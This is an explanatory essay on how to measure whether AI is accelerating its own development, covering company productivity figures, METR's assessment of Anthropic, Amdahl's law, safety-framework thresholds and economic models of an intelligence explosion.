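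OpenAI's success rate leaves out cases that the classifier could not clearly label as successes or failures. If agents succeeded in 50 tasks out of 100, failed in 20 and had unclear results in 30, the published rate would be 71%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so a rising rate could mean that the agents have improved or that researchers have become better at choosing tasks for them. However, OpenAI reports that its staff have been delegating harder tasks, which would tend to lower the rate.

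The companies also define "success" differently. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as a success only if the agent needed no corrections. OpenAI counts many tasks as successes even though people stepped in. Comparing the two companies' success rates therefore shows little about which had the better agents.

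By another widely quoted measure, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The measure counts running time, so one researcher who kept four agents running for just over six hours in a workday would reach about the same ratio even if the agents achieved nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes that the figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

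The median user in OpenAI's research organisation was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These users include managers and people who maintain the computing systems. They were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began tracking in January 2025, but the company points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. The extra chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

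OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch's categories. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction, while writing research code, technical help and monitoring training runs had all grown. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. But the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a five-word decision such as "train on the second dataset" may determine a month's work. Counting text could therefore understate AI's part in the decisions, which counting code tends to overstate.

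One of OpenAI's simplest measures, which needs no AI judge, is the number of questions researchers post in a main internal channel for technical support. That number has fallen, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance dropped. As far as OpenAI knows, people have not moved their questions to another human-run channel. The drop is good evidence that agents help with faults in the computing systems, but it is not evidence of whether they help with research ideas.

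### Direct work on training

A few examples concern training itself. In one, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested settings one at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

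In 2024, by contrast, Meta's recovery software for Llama 3 could handle only the kinds of fault its engineers had planned for. Claude worked out the cause of a new kind, so its case is an example of AI direction as well as automation, although an engineer had given it the job. This is a single case that the company chose to publish, and it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

Anthropic runs a more systematic test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

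Claude's 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, as Anthropic itself says, and engineers have usually removed most of the obvious waste from a frontier company's code. Real training also spends its time on many different things. If Claude made a step that takes 10% of a run instantaneous, the run would still take 90% as long. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude can make real training 52 times as fast. Claude also isn't necessarily 13 times as good as a person, because the human figure is based on what someone achieved in a few hours, not the most they could do.

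The test leaves out most of what a training team has to decide. People supplied the goal, the small model and the correctness checks. Claude didn't have to choose the data, predict whether a method would work on a larger model or keep thousands of chips running together. But because the test stays the same, it shows a large improvement between models at one well-defined job.

Anthropic also published figures for its April 2026 safety project, in which agents designed their own experiments on how to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure OpenAI's researchers had used in 2023. Two people recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about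 ten times as long. Their solution also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where it would have to work to help train a successor.

### When staff estimate their own speed

Surveys can cover work that logs don't capture, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cites research by METR showing that software developers can overestimate the benefit.

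By October, the estimates had risen again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. These figures came partly from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

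The second objection follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to itself:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times as fast that share becomes. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of the work of developing a model, while the rest, such as waiting for long experiments, takes as long as before. If the faster part becomes 4 times as fast, the whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. If it becomes 12 times as fast, the whole becomes 2.2 times as fast. So the staff's estimate of *s* can triple while overall development speeds up by only about a fifth.

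This helps explain how the staff could report such large gains while their employer reported a much smaller one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it.

For its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge how far its models could automate research, because most of its tests had become too easy, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its first review of the report, in May, METR (2026) said that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk, and criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the total, as a "no".

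### What an outside evaluator could check

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team took a much closer look, examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

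METR's findings agree with the company's account of who does the work. According to Globaia's summary, AI mainly helps researchers and does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The researchers did report "signs of life" in that direction. This is consistent with an index on which Claude leads a quarter of the work and completes none of it without people.

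METR also concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is a different measure from the 80% of merged code, which is a share of lines, and neither figure means that AI does 80% of the research.

Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

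METR's judgement is still more credible than Anthropic's own account, because METR's researchers saw the evidence and could say publicly that Anthropic had removed some of it. But METR examined only Anthropic, so its work doesn't verify Google's figure for AI's share of its code or OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern.

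## Testing for a tipping point

People who say that AI development has reached a tipping point, or soon will, may have any of three changes in mind:

- Full automation: AI systems complete a whole development cycle, from choosing the goal to delivering a finished successor, without people.
- A stated speed-up: AI makes progress a certain number of times as fast as it would otherwise be, such as twice or five times.
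- Self-sustaining acceleration: each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

Any of these can happen without the others. Agents might build a successor entirely on their own but take as long as people do and cost more, which would be full automation without a speed-up. Researchers who work twice as fast with AI have a speed-up without full automation, and if they stay at twice the speed, the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Acceleration could also sustain itself while people still do a tenth of the research.

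I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses several economic models to show that an explosion might not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

A growing share of AI-written code or AI-led tasks is not enough to show a tipping point either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation alone does not demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a change to one component does not necessarily make a system better at research in general.

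### Full automation

To show that AI had completed a whole cycle, a laboratory would need to log every step and every human intervention, from the choice of goal, through pre-training and post-training, to the decision that the successor was good enough. The successor would also have to beat its predecessor on tests that neither system had learned to exploit.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between being able to automate research and actually doing so. They call AI research automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ researchers after that, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. An auditor who waits until companies no longer employ researchers could therefore recognize the change years late. The cost condition helps auditors avoid the opposite mistake of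 calling research automatable too early, since a laboratory could stage an impressive autonomous run by spending far more on agents than it would have spent on people.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that researchers in China uploaded on 10 September 2026, divides the handover of AI development from people to AI into five levels. According to Live Science, people lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it also improves the way it improves itself.

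The scale helps describe who does what, but a high level doesn't mean a large gain. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own loop for robot skills at the first three levels, although the underlying model never changes. A high level doesn't mean strong evidence either, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats autonomy and strength of evidence as separate aspects of a claim. For example, Weco's test of using an improved agent to propose rewrites in AIDE² belongs near the top of the scale, but its results were inconclusive.

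Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Peter Bentley called the idea that AIs will start generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He thinks a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real-world settings. This is a stricter standard than most laboratories use. If a model designed and trained its successor, that would be a major change even if people had made the chips. But Bentley may be right that hardware would limit how far such a process could go.

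By any of these standards, AI had not fully automated its own development by late 2026. Anthropic's index put none of the company's work at the level where people have no involvement. Der Spiegel (2026) cites an expert named Yang, who says that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that researchers' attempts to have models train new AI systems brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reads Anthropic's charts as showing research getting closer and closer to full autonomy.

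Some people inside the companies expect the change soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, and calls this a reluctant view. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the ability to "pace" automated AI research, partly on the grounds that their companies are close to fully automating it. These employees are making a forecast, though they can see work that outsiders can't.

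AI training had clearly not reached a tipping point by early 2024. People made the decisions in every row of the Llama 3 table. AI wrote training data and judged answers, but within procedures that people designed and ran.

### A stated speed-up

A claim that AI has sped up progress needs a speedup factor, a baseline and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Without that estimate, readers could credit AI when a company's models improve twice as fast only because it has bought more chips or hired more people.

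Amdahl's law also sets an upper limit on the speed-up. With *p* again the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* how many times as fast that share becomes,

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI's part of the work takes no time, *p* ÷ *s* falls to zero and the speed-up reaches its maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If that part was 26% of the original time, the maximum is 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times. To double the overall pace, AI has to remove at least half of the original time. If AI makes its part only four times as fast, that part has to make up two-thirds of the original time for the overall pace to double.

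Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that Claude "leads", while this formula uses a share of time. The tasks in the index may take very different amounts of time, and a person still has to approve each result. Some tasks also don't affect the finishing date. If an engineer used to write code while waiting for an experiment to end, automating the code doesn't make the experiment end sooner. But AI also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead. Putting 26% into the formula gives a factor of 1.35, and the true factor could be lower or higher.

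The formula also assumes that the project stays the same. Agents could shorten the project by finding a method that needs fewer experiments, or lengthen it by producing so many results that people take longer to choose between them.

#### The thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that require stronger safeguards for a model if it speeds up AI development enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and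 sustains that pace for several months.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used an even longer baseline period. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The next was achieving in one year what would take two years at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured this progress in effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

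By the formula, AI must remove at least half of the development time to reach Anthropic's doubling, and at least 80% to reach OpenAI's factor of five. A fixed baseline makes sense here, because a laboratory that compared each year only with the year before could speed up by 40% every year without ever crossing a twofold threshold. After three years, it would be working 2.7 times as fast. However, Anthropic's calculation includes growth in chips as well as better methods, so an auditor also has to work out how much of any acceleration AI caused.

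In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model does not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own model, but it agrees with the company's August risk report, which put the speed-up below twofold.

METR's October assessment, which found that the pace had doubled and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, puts the speed-up closer to the line. If the earlier pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The 80% is a guess, far too rough to distinguish 1.7 from 2, and METR's earlier pace may not match the 2018–2024 average in Anthropic's policy. But the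 assessment suggests that AI has sped up progress by a factor well above 1, at least at this one company, and that a factor of five is still a long way off.

#### Years into months

A paper published on 28 September 2026 considers a much larger factor. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reports that the 22 authors think AI could, within two years, carry out most AI research projects that now take people months. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of progress are compressed into months or less.

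Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, describes one scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. If we take that to mean four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast, and AI would have to remove at least 92% of the time the same work now takes.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) explains why the authors expect the labour to be available. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now work on the most advanced models. Yet even a million agents would have to wait for a training run that takes ten weeks. Olson reports that the authors list long training runs among the obstacles, along with limited computing power, the difficulty of automating everything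 and diminishing returns, and that they consider an explosion far from certain. Their main argument is that governments would have little time to react if one began.

In August 2025, forecasters also thought a smaller factor was unlikely. In a METR pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8%.

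#### Early 2024

Nobody appears to have measured a speed-up from AI at a frontier laboratory in early 2024. The safety frameworks include 2024 in their baseline by convention, which isn't evidence that AI had no effect. Other evidence suggests the effect was small. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not conclusively above zero, and one influential study found that AI slowed them down.

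AI may have saved time elsewhere. Google's AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human ones, and AI judges can label data overnight. But its experiments compared the labels' quality and price, not how much sooner a finished model arrived. If AI had cut total development time by 5%, progress would have been about 1.05 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, AI would have had to cut that time by half, when the best Claude model could handle software tasks of about four minutes.

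According to the Future of Life Institute, 53% of respondents to a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as technological progress becoming more than ten times as fast within five years because AI had automated most research and development.

### Acceleration that sustains itself

To show that progress feeds on itself, an auditor needs results from several generations of models. A single doubling of the pace isn't enough, however well documented. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a useful criterion: each system in turn has to help build a successor that is better at improving AI, either because it needs less work for a similar gain or because it gets a bigger gain from the same resources. It's important to measure the work because progress can speed up simply because more people and machines are working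 in parallel, even while each improvement takes more effort than the last.

#### The growth model

Economists have a simple model for this question, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let *R* stand for research input. Then

Improvement per year = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

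Here λ is the return to more research. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the improvement. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

Growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a fixed research input, growth slows down as *A* rises, because the easy ideas have gone. AI changes this by making the research input grow with the quality of the software. Suppose AI has a weight *f* in research, meaning that a 1% increase in AI's contribution raises the total research input by *f*%. If AI's contribution grows in step with *A* while the number of people and chips stays fixed, *R* grows as *A*^*f*, and so

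Growth rate of *A* varies as *A*^(*f*λ − β)

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which requires *f* to be greater than β ÷ λ. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, *f* must be above 83%. These numbers and the doubling times below are illustrative. The doubling times assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| AI's weight in research (*f*) | First doubling of *A* | Second doubling | Third doubling |
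|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 15.8 months | 20.9 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 11.4 months | 10.7 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |

At a weight of 50%, AI helps a great deal, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. At 90%, progress accelerates even though people still matter. But the growth rate would take more than nine years to double, so an auditor might not notice that the threshold had been crossed.

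At 100%, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to less than eight years, and *A* becomes infinite within that time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical result, though in reality something would stop the process first.

The outcome also depends on λ and β. If λ were 0.8 instead of 1.2, growth would slow even if AI did all the research, so Good's conclusion doesn't follow from full automation alone.

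#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to fill in a version of this model with real data. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch's data, a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one extra point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient.

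They then need to know how much research this takes. Each year, algorithms needed about a third of the previous year's computing power to reach the same ability, while research effort roughly tripled. On those figures, 15% more efficiency requires about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point of ability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

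To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no benefit, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

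The gap between 9% and 15% depends on very uncertain figures. The fourfold gain comes from one model and the 16 points from another. The staff's estimate is probably too high, and labour is only one input into research, so the true gain per point over the period was probably below 9%. However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition concerns the latest models, whose effect may be much larger. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were twice as productive as they had been with an earlier model a few months before. If fewer than five points separated those two models, the reported gain would exceed 15% per point. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, so they don't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, but they do show why a figure from the spring isn't enough to judge whether it had by the autumn.

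The 15% threshold could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, and switching from one to another changes the threshold a lot, even if their other assumptions stay the same.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 18% |
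| Pre-training, the value used | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even a gain of 9% per point would be enough, which would reverse the conclusion, while the lowest would put AI far from the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than algorithms have improved, each improvement takes more research, and the threshold is higher.

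Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to estimate AI's weight from a company's budget. The method assumes that the company spends efficiently, so the share it spends on running AI researchers reflects their importance. The gain per point is that share multiplied by a number for how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the old one, which existing estimates put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI models. No company has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

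The evidence suggests that feedback in early 2024 was well below any of these thresholds. If AI's benefit to engineers was still hard to distinguish from zero a year later, each extra point of ability can't have raised research productivity by much. AI-written training data fed into new models, so a loop existed in the loose sense. But although Meta used an older model to help select Llama 3's training data, that doesn't show that Llama 3 made the next improvement easier to find.

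### Can scarce computing power block the loop?

All these calculations assume that AI research can keep improving as fast as the labour behind it, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If every new idea needs an experiment, a laboratory that adds a million AI researchers but no chips may not progress much faster than before.

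Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the opposite case, that AI systems could become dramatically more capable on existing hardware through software improvements such as new network designs, training methods and data. Companies could also run far more AI systems as researchers than there are leading human researchers. This kind of progress could be especially fast because it would not have to wait for new chip factories.

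The disagreement is largely about whether thinking can replace experiments. A team of very good researchers might choose better experiments, learn more from each one, or test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. If so, more AI labour would speed up research considerably, even with the same chips. One attempt to measure this trade-off from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power was inconclusive.

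Evidence about scale favours the sceptics, though not decisively. One analysis found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would help only if the developer had enough computing power to use it, and AI abilities would stop rising if the supply of chips stopped growing. But developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looking for such methods. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

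Even without a shortage of chips, the loop could stall because AI helps more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing power in a training run. If AI improves only one of them, even without limit, the run can become at most twice as efficient. Some steps also have a ceiling. For example, code that already gets 50% of what a chip can do can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Progress may speed up while easy improvements remain and then slow down again.

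A temporary spurt of this kind could easily look like a tipping point, because it would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and laboratories would report rising speed-ups. An auditor could look at where the gains come from. The spurt is more likely to end soon if nearly all of them come from making existing code run faster, which software can check immediately, and few come from new network designs.

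An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, but much more slowly at other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

There is also a slower way around the shortage. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that this feedback, combined with feedback between fields of research, can offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. But chips and data centres take time to build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

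The arguments about bottlenecks give good reason to doubt that an acceleration would last long, but they are weaker evidence against a short spurt, which could still be important. Two of the economists behind the calibration say in a note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Conitzer argued in November 2026 that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

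Better data would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The 28 September paper recommends that governments require similar figures. InfoCom's account also includes how much companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions, which is not on the economists' list.

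A laboratory could also test for a compute bottleneck directly by randomly assigning teams different amounts of research labour and computing power. This would be expensive, though using AI labour in place of extra people would cut the cost. The cheapest option is to survey research managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect little from more researchers alone but a lot from both, computing power is probably the bottleneck.
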